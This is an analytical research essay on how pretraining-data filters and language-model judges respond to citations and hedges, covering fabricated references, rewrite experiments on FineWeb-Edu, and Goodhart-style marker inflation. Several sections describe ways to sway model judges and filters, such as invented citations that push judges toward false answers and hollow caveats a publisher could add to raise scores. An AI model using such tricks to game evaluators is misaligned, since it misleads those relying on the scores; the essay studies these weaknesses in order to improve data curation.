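Fabricated references have also reached documents that no journal reviews. Zhao and colleagues point to a *Science* report on fake citations in a high-profile US government report on children's health, and to an April 2026 *New York Times* story in which a top law firm attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) covers a case at the consulting firm KPMG. *False citing*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that a South Korean journal retracted a government-funded study of China's space industry after errors were found in 17 of its roughly 40 references. One reference was a Chinese policy document on eye health, which sounds real but has little to do with space.

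These cases became news because the institutions are prominent, so they don't show how common the problem is. Zhao and colleagues expect it to be worse in government reports, legal filings and journalism than in science, because those fields lack comparable indexes and layers of review. This is reasonable, but they didn't count anything outside science. Nobody seems to have audited encyclopedias or newspapers on the scale of the scholarly audits.

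Much less is known about ordinary web pages. The audits checked references in papers and mostly excluded those that pointed to websites. Dolezal and colleagues counted links on web pages without following them. The rates found in papers may not apply to web pages. A health blog has no peer reviewers, which should make invented references more likely, but many pages cite nothing. Counting dead links wouldn't reliably measure fabrication, because real pages often disappear.

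The excess method might work here. Someone could collect web pages that cite journal articles by title, from crawls before and after 2022, and measure what share of the titles match no known article. Pages from before ChatGPT would give the normal rate of failed matches caused by typing errors and obscure sources. This method would miss pages that cite "a Harvard study" without giving a title, which may be more common.

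Papers, like web pages, end up in training data. Zhao and colleagues note that developers often train models on the open-access papers these audits cover, and they worry that future models will learn the fabricated references, though they didn't test this. At their August 2025 rates, about one reference in 260 in new arXiv papers would be fabricated, and about one in 52 in new SSRN papers. Later corrections help only if dataset builders fetch the corrected version, because a copy from 2025 still contains the fake reference.

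## Do the filters used on training data prefer the look of careful text?

Quality filters tend to score a web page higher when it is rewritten to read like an encyclopedia, even if the rewrite is meant to keep the facts the same. It is less clear whether they also favour hedges and citations. The experiment that found the preference for encyclopedic style didn't vary either one, and some programs that clean web text delete citations before a filter scores the page.

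### The same page in Wikipedia's style

For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, rewrite each one as a Wikipedia article. They instructed the model to keep every fact, even unimportant ones, to add nothing new, and to stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions using the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two filters that Nvidia released with another corpus, Nemotron-CC.

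| Filter | Mean score, original pages | Mean score, rewritten pages | Pages that went from 2 or lower to passing at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The abstract gives the share of decisions reversed for FineWeb-Edu as about 7%, but the body gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and 7% for the Mixtral filter. The 6% figure is probably safer.

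Six per cent is more than it sounds, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens in the first place. If pages pass at roughly the same rate as tokens, rewriting the whole of FineWeb this way would make the kept portion about two-thirds larger. (That ignores any pages that rewriting pushed below the threshold, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't count.)

FineWeb-Edu's average score rose the least of the three, but it did worst at the very highest scores. With the threshold raised to 4, it still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages.

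In a second run, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the rewritten pages a higher average score than the originals in every area. In books and literature, the 25th-percentile rewritten page scored nearly as high as the median original.

One of the pages was a review of a chocolate and rose tea. The rewritten version has a heading about a "Notable Cup of Tea" and describes the experience of "a user" in the third person, but it contains nothing that a school would teach. Rewriting raised the page's score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, FineWeb-Edu's pass mark.

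The tea review also lost a hedge. The reviewer had written "I think" before explaining that the chips had made the bottom of the cup sweeter. In the rewritten version, the position of the chips "resulted in" the sweetness. The page's score rose by more than two points, even though its claim about cause had become less careful. One example can't show that filters penalize hedges, but it does show that a page can sound more encyclopedic while hedging less carefully.

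### Style or tidiness?

One defense of the filters is that the rewritten pages really were better. Web pages contain typos, chatter and loose ends, and a model rewriting them in Wikipedia's style will remove some of these without losing a fact. Another of the originals, a blog post inviting readers to reply with a haiku, included "lol" and a smiley, and the rewrite removed both. FineWeb-Edu's rubric requires a coherent page for the third point, so part of the increase in scores may just be the filter working as intended.

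That can't fully explain the tea review, though. The third point also requires a page to introduce key concepts from a school curriculum, and tidying a review of a cup of tea can't add those. At least some of the increase must be a mistake by the rubric's own standard.

A different control would help separate the explanations: the same model could rewrite the pages as tidy personal letters, with the same facts and length. If the letters gained as much as the Wikipedia articles, tidiness would explain the result. If they gained much less, the filters would favor the encyclopedic voice itself. Testing the effect of epistemic markers would require adding or removing only the hedges, or only the citations.

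It would also help to check that the rewriting preserved the facts. When the model rewrote a page about a lesson on binary code, it added a final sentence recommending the material to teachers, although the prompt had forbidden new content. The page's score hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.15. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and describe their numbers as approximate.

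They also asked whether the fault lay in the small classifiers or in the annotator model they imitate. Master's students, three to a page, rated 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's rubric. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a newer version of the model that labelled pages for FineWeb-Edu. This suggests that the annotator was too generous, and that even a classifier that imitated it perfectly could be too.

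However, the 0.77 is not an estimate for ordinary web pages, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then sampled them so that Llama's scores were spread evenly from low to high. High scores are uncommon on the web, so a sample with this many of them will include a good number of pages that Llama scored too high by chance. A second rater, whether a student or another model, would tend to score those pages lower. The paper also doesn't report how well the students agreed with each other, or make clear whether they read the original pages or the rewritten ones.

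### Filters that learn from examples

FineWeb-Edu's filter imitates a model that applies a rubric, but many other filters have no rubric. Their builders collect a fairly small reference set of text they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or selected answers to questions. They then train a classifier to tell the reference set from ordinary web text, and keep the web pages it scores as most similar to the reference set.

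People usually assume that this selects pages resembling the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that it often doesn't. (The first version, from 2025, had the blunter title *The Data-Quality Illusion*.) Their explanation starts from the score that an ideal classifier would give to a page *x*:

*s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))*

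Here *p_ref(x)* is how likely such a page is in the reference set, and *p_web(x)* is how likely it is on the ordinary web. The score rises with *p_ref(x)* / *p_web(x)*, so a page can score well by being common in the reference set or rare on the web.

Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web. Its score is 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. Another kind makes up 0.1% of the reference set and 0.001% of the web, so its score is 0.99. A strict filter would keep the second kind and drop the first, even though the first is twenty times as common in the text the builder wanted to imitate.

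Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring shares of a web corpus, then measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference set. With most of the reference sets, the predictions improved at first and then got worse as the filtering became stricter. They should have kept improving if stricter filtering brought the training data closer to the reference set. With two of the sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filtering produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web did.

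To find out why, they divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions for the highest-scoring part, which was the least like ordinary web text. It made predictions much worse for the lowest-scoring part, so the classifier had in effect filtered the reference set as well as the web.

The same formula can be applied to epistemic markers. If 40% of reference documents have citations but only 10% of web pages do (both numbers are invented), a citation makes a page four times as likely to come from the reference set, other things being equal. If publishers added citations until 40% of web pages had them, a newly trained classifier would no longer score pages higher for having them, but a builder who kept using the old classifier would still favor those pages.

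Whether a real classifier gives higher scores to pages with citations depends on what distinguishes the two collections it is trained to tell apart. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier with OpenOrca as its reference set had unintentionally learned to give shorter pages higher scores, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than the web pages they used. One attempt to correct this by changing the training examples failed, and another succeeded. The classifier with KnowledgePile as its reference set did not favor shorter pages. The researchers note that such unwanted features are hard to find, and they didn't look for hedges or citations.

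They also tested whether a higher score means better data, using a definition of "better" that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Dataset A counts as better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B more accurately than a model trained on B does. This is possible because clean text can be easier to learn from. When they shuffled words in some documents to make the text worse, the definition mostly ranked the mixtures as expected.

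The filter's scores did not produce such a ranking. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on the top 5% did, possibly because the middling pages were more varied. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters measure something closer to similarity of style or subject than to general quality. The tea review fits that conclusion, although its score came from a different kind of filter.

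### How much of a citation reaches the filter

A citation can raise or lower a page's score only if it is still there when the filter runs. Before filtering, corpus builders convert each web page from HTML, the code behind it, into plain text. According to *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025), the older corpus C4 uses text files supplied by Common Crawl, while FineWeb's builders extract the text themselves with a program called trafilatura.

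This step can remove links. Many careful bloggers cite a study by linking a phrase such as "a trial from 2014" to the paper. The paper's address is in the page's code, not the visible text, so it survives only if the extraction program writes it out. Otherwise the filter receives only the phrase, and the blogger looks no better sourced than someone who made the trial up. Addresses that a writer types out in full can survive, as two did in the picture credits of the FineWeb page about binary code.

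This could put honest writers at a disadvantage, because a working link to a real paper may be lost, while a fabricated reference with authors, a title and a journal typed out on the page will remain.

Cleaning can also remove signs of whether a claim has a source. Henriksson and colleagues note that C4's builders deleted two markers common on Wikipedia: "[1]", which points to a footnote, and "[citation needed]", an editor's warning that a claim has no source. Without them, a supported sentence and an unsupported one can look exactly alike. Deleting the markers presumably made C4's text more readable, but it removed a distinction that few places on the web mark.

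Filters can also process only a limited amount of text at once. All three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested use the same small embedding model, which takes at most 512 tokens, or about 400 English words. Unless a builder splits long pages into pieces, the filter doesn't process a long article's reference list or any limitations near its end. Hedges in the introduction and a "medically reviewed" line under the title are more likely to count.

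Some filters treat references as low-quality text. For FinerWeb-10BT, Henriksson and colleagues set out to clean FineWeb line by line, without throwing away whole pages. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each line of 20,000 documents as clean or name what was wrong with it. The model produced 547 labels, which the researchers reduced to eight categories of low-quality text. One category, "Bibliographical & Citation References", covered 8,768 of 328,472 lines, or 2.67%. It held nearly a fifth of the low-quality lines, and only the category for formatting and errors was bigger.

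Henriksson and colleagues then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and used it to remove lines from a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. It identified references more reliably than any other category. Removing references makes some sense, because they define high-quality text as continuous prose from the main part of a page, and a list of volume and page numbers isn't that. The classifier also processed each line separately, so it could not take into account whether a reference supported anything in the article above it.

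A filter like this removes references that are on lines of their own, whether real or fabricated, so it doesn't favour the look of careful text. It leaves the body of the article alone, so a sentence such as "Seal and colleagues found that coffee increases urine" stays in the corpus without the reference a reader would need to check it.

### What the rubrics ask for

The FineWeb-Edu rubric does not mention sources, hedges or opposing views. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) used a rubric that mentions sources. Gaperon is a family of French and English language models from Inria, a French research institute. The team wanted a filter for good writing in general, not only for teaching material.

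Godey and colleagues prompted the annotator, again Llama 3.1 70B, to consider each page's accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness, then give it a single grade of low, medium or high. Accuracy includes "use of credible sources (if mentioned)" and the absence of misinformation. They collected grades for 500,000 pages, trained a small classifier on those grades, and ran it on about 7.5 billion documents, each cut off at 512 tokens.

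This is a sensible list, but it doesn't strongly reward sourcing. The words "if mentioned" mean that a page doesn't need any sources. If it has some, Llama can judge whether they look credible but can't open them. Because each page gets only one grade, good grammar and a clear structure could also make up for poor sources, and the grade wouldn't show it.

The small classifier adds more uncertainty because its grades don't always match Llama's. On 10,000 test pages, it graded 2,630 as high, but Llama had given 700 of those, more than a quarter, a lower grade. Most of the disagreements were between high and medium. Even if Llama always detected doubtful-looking sources, the classifier that filtered the corpus might not have learned to.

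Some rubrics, like those of CuraWeb and CORTEX, include questions about reasoning or facts. According to Henriksson and colleagues, Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare documents on qualities including style, educational value and factuality in an earlier project, QuRating.

The public rubric for propella-1 comes closest to scoring fairness, because it gives credit for weighing several perspectives and mentioning drawbacks. Idahl and colleagues have applied it to a large part of the web. Neither this rubric nor Gaperon's scores hedging.

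A filter can favour hedges even if its rubric doesn't mention them, just as FineWeb-Edu's filter can favour Wikipedia although its rubric doesn't mention it. An annotator asked about "credible sources" or "detailed reasoning" has to infer these qualities from the text, and may rely partly on hedges to do so.

### Do filters keep more machine-written pages?

The Wikipedia experiment provides some evidence that they might. The rewritten pages count as machine-written text because a language model had changed them substantially, and all three filters preferred them on average to the originals, nearly all of which people had presumably written. But Qwen had been told to sound like an encyclopedia, so the filters may have favored that style whoever wrote it. In that case, a person who writes like an encyclopedia might gain just as much, and a publisher who asks a model for a breathless product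 list might gain nothing.

The reference sets are another reason to suspect that filters prefer the look of careful text. OpenOrca consists largely of answers written by GPT models, and OpenHermes, which helped to train the filter for the well-known DCLM corpus, is a collection of synthetic data for training assistants. A classifier that learns to tell such answers from ordinary web text could easily learn what an assistant sounds like, including any habits of hedging and balance. Still, given the results from Nait Saada and colleagues, we can't assume that a filter selects text like its reference set. The researchers also didn't measure how much of the selected text was machine-written.

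Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, made a more direct comparison, using YouTube comments rather than web pages. They collected comments people posted in 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common, and had language models write comments on the same videos. In the simplest setup, one model wrote all the comments for a video. In the most elaborate, about fifteen models each wrote with an assigned topic or attitude that the researchers had drawn from the real comments.

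Single comments are too short for the usual filters, so the researchers joined them into documents of 256 to 512 tokens. They removed duplicates, hard-to-read text and text that a language model predicted too poorly, then scored the rest for educational value and quality. The human comments and those from the most elaborate setup passed these filters most often. Educational scores were similar for all groups, and mostly low. Quality scores clustered in the middle for models that had no assigned topics and were more spread out for the human comments.

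So in this test the filters showed no general preference for machine-written text. Variety mattered, because much of the process removes repetition, and a single model repeats itself. This may not hold for web pages. A crawl contains pages from many models and prompts, so repetition would be harder to detect across a million sites than among one model's comments on one video. YouTube comments also rarely cite anything, so Tripto and colleagues can't say much about epistemic markers.

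A better test would be fairly easy to run. FineWeb-Edu includes its scores, and Pew's main detector of machine-written text has public weights. Someone could run the detector on recent pages just above and just below the threshold and compare the shares flagged as machine-written. They would have to compare pages on the same subject, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the classifier scores science pages among the highest. If machines write fewer science pages than travel pages, human writing could seem to score higher only because more of it is about science.

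### The case for the filters

Models trained on filtered text usually do better on tests. Nait Saada and colleagues tried filtering with five reference sets, and with four of them, accuracy on easy school science questions generally rose as the filtering became stricter. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical pages, the strictest filtering lowered accuracy, perhaps because the selected text was too specialized.

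Another experiment used one filter's output as the reference set for a second filter. The first filter's top 20% of the web corpus contained far more text than the model needed, and a model trained on that text answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. A model trained on the second filter's top 1% reached 53.8%. Neither model had to repeat any text, so a shortage of good text can't explain the difference.

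Removing references doesn't seem to have done obvious harm either. Henriksson and colleagues trained small models on their cleaned text and on the original, five times each. On a common-sense test about how everyday scenes continue, the models trained on cleaned text reached the others' best score about 6,000 training steps sooner, or in nearly a third fewer steps. But the cleaning removed other things besides references, and the test doesn't measure how well a model cites sources.

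Higher test scores don't quite prove that a filter selects better text. Godey and colleagues report that the filters tend to give very high scores to test questions that have leaked onto the web with their answers. A page of exam questions with explanations is good teaching material by almost any rubric, so a filter can raise a model's score partly by putting the test questions in its training data. Godey and colleagues also cite Wettig and colleagues' finding that much of FineWeb-Edu's success comes from its preference for subjects that the tests also favour, such as science and academic writing. If so, the filter's preference for a certain style may contribute less to the benchmark gains than its preference for certain subjects.

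The Gaperon models show how far benchmark scores and writing quality can diverge. They did poorly on benchmarks for their size, but a language model judging the fluency and coherence of continued texts tended to rate an early version of Gaperon above its competitors in both French and English. This isn't a clean comparison of filters, because more than a quarter of the early training text also came from FineWeb-Edu, and the language model used as judge may itself be biased toward style.

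Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using filters mainly to remove bad text, not to select a tiny elite. A dataset builder who took this advice might lower the threshold and keep more pages that are plain and accurate but don't sound like an encyclopedia. But style would still matter near the new threshold. The haiku post originally scored just below 0, and after rewriting it scored 1.79, which rounds to 2, enough for the looser version of FineWeb-Edu.

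## Can fake citations and hedges fool a language model that scores documents?

Invented citations can fool even strong language models, at least when the model has to pick the correct one of two short answers. Hedges mostly make a correct answer look worse, though this varies a lot between models. Both effects matter for a filter that scores pages on how honestly they treat evidence, because an annotator model would have to apply the rubric. But most of the experiments test models that grade other models' answers ("LLM-as-a-judge"), which differs from scoring web pages in several ways.

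### Wrong answers with invented citations

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three recent models as judges on 500 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Each example had a correct and an incorrect answer. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the incorrect answers, adding one or two made-up citations and some academic jargon without changing their claims. For example, one question asks what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer was that nothing in particular happens, while the incorrect one cited a 2021 paper in which "Sokolov et al." documented that phones die.

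The judge received both answers in random order and had to pick the correct one without explaining its choice. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Standard prompt | After reviewing its own verdict | With a warning about citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

With the standard prompt, Gemma did no better than a coin. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the judges were right before anyone doctored the answers, so some of these mistakes could be plain ignorance. Probably not many, though. In another test built from TruthfulQA, the wrong answers sounded very confident but had no citations, and Gemma was right 92.8% of the time. (Phrases like "an indisputable fact" may also make a wrong answer easier to spot.)

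The warning in the last column is an example of bias-aware prompting, which means naming a particular bias in the judge's instructions. It told the judge that fake citations and jargon don't make an answer more correct, and not to penalize an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure. A general request to be fair wasn't enough, since the standard prompt already told the judge to focus on facts and avoid "any potential bias".

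A builder who wanted to score epistemic honesty couldn't copy this warning unchanged, because it also instructs the judge to ignore the "presence or absence of references". That instruction makes sense if the only question is which answer is true, but a rubric for honesty is supposed to give credit for references. The builder would need a warning that gets the annotator to discount citations it can't confirm while still crediting good ones. Yin and colleagues didn't try a warning like that.

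### Why a second look helped less

The middle column shows a method that Yin and colleagues call self-debiasing. The model gives a verdict, acts as a critic to check that verdict for signs of a named bias, then decides again. This worked better than a warning for most of the biases they studied, such as a preference for longer answers, but worse for citations. Claude got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong at first. Self-debiasing corrected 28 of them, while the warning corrected 62.

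The critic usually identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labeled the verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question.

One example question was what link Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* confirmed. In the correct answer, the writer was "not totally sure" but said that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. In the other, the writer said that Wakefield had documented a link in 1998. The critic identified the paper as fraudulent and retracted, then concluded that the judge had probably picked the false answer because it addressed the question more directly.

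The critic was partly right, since Wakefield's paper is real and the answer does describe what he claimed. The critic's instructions also made its mistake likely. It had to decide whether the judge's decision was biased, but the judge had given no reasons, so the critic had to guess them. It also had to answer "no" in ambiguous cases. Asking whether the chosen answer was true might have worked better.

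Claude's errors don't seem to come from favoring its own verdict. When Yin and colleagues told Claude that the verdict came from a different model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points on any of the seven biases. It mattered more whether the critic had a specific bias to look for. A critic that looked for "any systematic bias" raised Claude's accuracy on the citation test only from 78.8% to 80.8%.

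An annotator could make the same mistake with a web page. FineWeb-Edu's annotator wrote a short justification before each score. A model scoring pages for honesty this way could note that a reference looks invented, then still give the page a high score because it is relevant and well organized.

### What a hedge costs

In the test with confident wrong answers, the correct answers were meant to be hedged. Claude still chose correctly 99.0% of the time, Gemma 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%, so hedging seems to have put the correct answers at little disadvantage.

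Yin and colleagues' example of a hedged answer is that "nothing in particular happens" to your hair and fingernails after you die, but that isn't a hedge. If many of the other correct answers were like it, the test mostly measured how the judges react to overconfidence.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used older models but tested hedges more directly. It added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content, and people checked the results. In one task, the judge saw a single answer next to a reference answer and said whether it was correct. In the other, the judge chose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. The table shows how often each judge was right. The single-answer columns cover only correct answers written by GPT-4.

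| Judge | Single answer, plain | Single answer, hedged | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers once they were hedged, even though it was given the reference answer. Some of the hedges sound like refusals ("I cannot provide a definitive answer, but..."), and the model might have taken them that way. Human judges didn't, and in a smaller test they judged 87.3% of the plain answers and 87.0% of the hedged ones correctly.

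The Llama-3-70B row is the most relevant because FineWeb-Edu's builders used that model as their annotator. The model lost only three points on single answers but 16.5 on pairs. In a further test, it compared answers from a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model, where both answers could be right or both wrong. It preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after they were hedged. Without a clear error to find, it seems to have relied more on how sure the answer sounded.

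This fits the earlier result that models acting as peer reviewers scored papers lower after someone added hedges. An annotator with no instructions about hedging may therefore mark down writers who admit doubt. A rubric that gave credit for hedges would push scores up instead, but none of these experiments used one, so they can't show whether the annotator would then reward every hedge.

### When references lower the score

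Adding references can also hurt. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to raise a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4o-mini, compares one model's answers with another's. They first sorted the questions into 11 broad subjects, collected real references for each subject, and put them at the end of the answers. They then found five to seven references that matched GPT-4's answer to each question and spread them through the text in a standard academic format.

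The first method cut the score by 49% and the second by 48%. The judge's output often listed "unnecessary" citations as a reason for the lower score.

These are relative losses, and Feuer and colleagues don't give the starting score. They used a small Llama model, and a similar one won only 4.3% of its comparisons in another of their experiments, so half of the score may have come from just a few answers. Still, neither method appeared to help.

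Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that judges are robust to common tricks with citations. "Robust" seems generous, because all of these references were real and a robust judge would have left the score about the same. In another test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, changing an important fact in every answer lowered a different model's score by only 13%. The two drops aren't strictly comparable, but a judge that penalizes real references more than false statements would be a bad choice for a filter meant to reward sourcing.

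Both results could be right because the experiments differ in several ways. Yin and colleagues asked which answer was correct, and their fake citations directly supported the disputed claim. If you don't know whether phones die when overcharged, a paper reporting that they do is relevant. Feuer and colleagues used a benchmark in which the judge picks the better answer overall and is instructed to value concise answers. Many of the questions are on topics such as programming, where a list of academic papers doesn't help much. The judge also has to explain its verdict, which could lead it to discount irrelevant references.

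(The judge's own explanation may not be the whole story. When Feuer and colleagues shortened another model's answers as much as possible, the score fell by 63%, so GPT-4o-mini didn't simply dislike unnecessary text.)

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, found that an invented citation affected some language-model judges much more than others. They added one to an answer in each of 150 pairs and checked whether the judge kept its original verdict. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the same question is repeated, so the study also measured how often that happened. ChatGPT kept its verdict in 66% of cases with the citation and 91% when the question was repeated unchanged. For GPT-4-turbo, the figures were 85% and 86%. The other four models were in between. This measure counts changes in either direction, so it does little to distinguish a judge that favors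 answers with citations from one that penalizes them.

The format of the citation mattered too. Made-up web addresses influenced the judges least, while made-up quotations and book references influenced them more. Unfortunately, typed-out references are also more likely than links to survive text extraction.

### Claims with citations attached

A citation can also make a model less likely to accept a claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, each with a real citation, an invented one, or none. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, measures how often a model responds wrongly, for example by denying a true claim.

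Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised errors in all seven models, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. Real citations raised errors on true claims in six of the seven. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors for Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, increased them for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made little difference for DeepSeek V3.2.

Khurana and colleagues suggest that some models treat a citation as a reason to check the claim, while others treat it as an endorsement. For Llama, Claude and GPT, there could be a simpler explanation. With citations attached, these models did better on false claims and worse on true ones, as they would if a citation just made them more likely to reject a claim without checking it.

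The real citations also weren't good evidence for the claims. They were real only in the sense that the cited works exist, and half came from a different field than the claim, so many presumably didn't support it. It is fairly reasonable for a model to become doubtful when a claim about photosynthesis cites a law report. In law, similarly, DeepSeek was wrong about 7% of claims when the citation was also legal, and about 36% when it came from another field.

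The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference, so someone faking a citation would gain no consistent advantage from choosing *Nature*. But these models were responding to single claims, not scoring documents. The results show that a citation can change how a model treats a claim, though not always by making the model trust it more.

### From pairs of answers to single pages

A corpus builder would ask the annotator to score one page at a time, not to choose the better of two. This may be safer. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) finds that irrelevant features a judge likes distort comparisons more than separate scores, and that a model can exploit them to make a worse answer win. Ye and colleagues, however, mostly used pairs because they thought a judge with no reference answer would have difficulty scoring objectively, since the context could easily influence it.

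The results on hedging don't settle this. Llama-3-70B was much less affected on single answers than on pairs, but GPT-4o lost 19 points on single answers and only five on pairs. The single answers also came with a reference answer, which a web page doesn't have.

Comparing two answers is easier than scoring a single page. In the phone example, the judge saw "nothing in particular happens" right next to the fake citation and only had to recognize which was true. A page about phone batteries would make the false claim without the correct answer beside it. TruthfulQA's misconceptions are also well known, so a large model probably saw the correct answers many times in training. An invented trial of an obscure supplement would be harder for it to judge.

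A longer page could make the annotator easier or harder to fool. It gives the annotator more chances to find a contradiction, and one fake reference may not affect the overall score much. But it also gives the annotator more to read, and a false claim can be harder to notice among forty true ones.

The models that score pages may also be weaker. The best judge in the citation test was Claude Opus 4.6, which would be expensive to run on hundreds of thousands of pages. The propella-1 models, which label pages directly, are all small. In the older hedging experiments, smaller models were generally less reliable, although GPT-4o was an exception on single answers. Khurana and colleagues found no such pattern for citations on true claims, and some of the most capable models were among the most affected.

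A warning would add only a few sentences to the prompt, while self-debiasing requires two more passes for each page. Either method would help only the annotator. The small classifier that then filters the corpus can't use a warning. Even if the annotator correctly gave low scores to pages with fake citations, the classifier would still have to find something in the text that separates them from pages with real ones. It might learn to give lower scores to all pages with citations, or it might rely on style, as small classifiers already seem to.

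These experiments all tested citations or wording that expresses confidence. None tested hollow caveats, such as "everyone's body is different", or token balance, such as "some people disagree". Those may be harder for an annotator to handle than fake citations because they are usually true. To reject "everyone's body is different", a model has to recognize that the sentence makes no difference to the advice, which it can't do just by recalling facts.

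The propella-1 rubric gives credit for mentioning drawbacks. A shop could try to earn that credit by adding a line saying that its air purifier "may not suit everyone", and the annotator might count that as a drawback.

This wouldn't be hard to test. Someone could take a few thousand pages and make three versions of each, one with a caveat that names a real condition, one with a hollow caveat of the same length, and one with a neutral sentence. An annotator with a rubric for honesty would then score each version separately. If the hollow caveat raised the score as much as the real one, the annotator would be rewarding the mere presence of a caveat. The same design would work for opposing views, comparing a fair summary of the other side's best evidence with an equally long passage of "critics say." The classifier trained on those scores should be tested the same way, since it determines which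 pages stay in the corpus.

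## What happens to a corpus when the markers are rewarded?

A filter that rewards epistemic markers works best when few careless pages contain them. As careless pages acquire markers, the same filter lets more text through, and a smaller share of that text is careful. It is hard to tell how far this has happened on the web, because hardly any publishers write for training filters and the evidence that markers spread in other ways is uneven.

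### Selecting from a fixed set of pages

Suppose a hypothetical crawl contains 1,000 pages, of which 200 are careful, and a filter keeps every page that has markers. If markers appear on 80% of the careful pages and 10% of the others, the filter keeps 160 careful pages and 80 careless ones. This raises the share of careful pages from a fifth to two-thirds.

If 60% of the careless pages have markers, the filter still keeps 160 careful pages, but it also keeps 480 careless ones, so only a quarter of the resulting corpus is careful.

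| Careless pages with markers | Pages kept | Share of kept pages that are careful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 67% |
| 30% | 400 | 40% |
| 60% | 640 | 25% |
| 80% | 800 | 20% |
| 95% | 920 | 17% |

At 80%, markers are equally common on both kinds of page, and the filter works no better than discarding 200 pages at random. Above that, it makes the corpus worse. This could happen if publishers work from a checklist and put markers on every page, while some careful writers answer the question in two plain sentences.

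The important figure is the ratio of how common markers are on careful pages to how common they are on careless ones, just as the ratio mattered for the writer who hedges weak claims more often than strong ones. Markers are eight times as common on careful pages in the first example, but only a third more common in the second.

A builder might mistake the decline for an improvement in the web, because she doesn't know which pages are careful and sees only that the number passing her filter has risen from 240 to 640. If she needs only 240 pages, she will probably raise the threshold to require more markers on each page.

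### Raising the threshold

To see what a higher threshold does, let a page's score be *P = S + D*. Here *S* is substance, the quality the builder wants, and *D* is display, which is anything that raises the score without adding substance. Assume that the two are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. Then the substance to expect from a page with score *P* is

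*E[S | P] = P × var(S) / (var(S) + var(D))*

where *var* is the variance, a measure of how much something differs from page to page. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts *S* from *P*, and with normal distributions the line gives the average exactly. If substance and display vary equally, a page that scores 2 points above average has, on average, 1 point of extra substance. If display has three times the variance, the same page has only half a point.

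Suppose the builder keeps the top tenth of pages, roughly as FineWeb-Edu does, and that substance has a standard deviation of 1. If the score measured substance perfectly, the kept pages would average 1.75 points more substance than the crawl. If display and substance have equal variance, the gain falls to 1.24 points, and if display has three times the variance, it falls to 0.88. The kept pages are still better than the crawl as a whole, and raising the threshold improves them further. But in the last case they also average 2.6 points more display, so the filter changes how the corpus sounds much more than it improves the substance.

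*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal. In its model of the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, and a threshold is applied to the proxy. This is the same calculation as the one above, in different notation.

| Variant | What breaks the link | Example with a training filter |
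|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects the errors in them | Kept pages have more display than average, as well as more substance |
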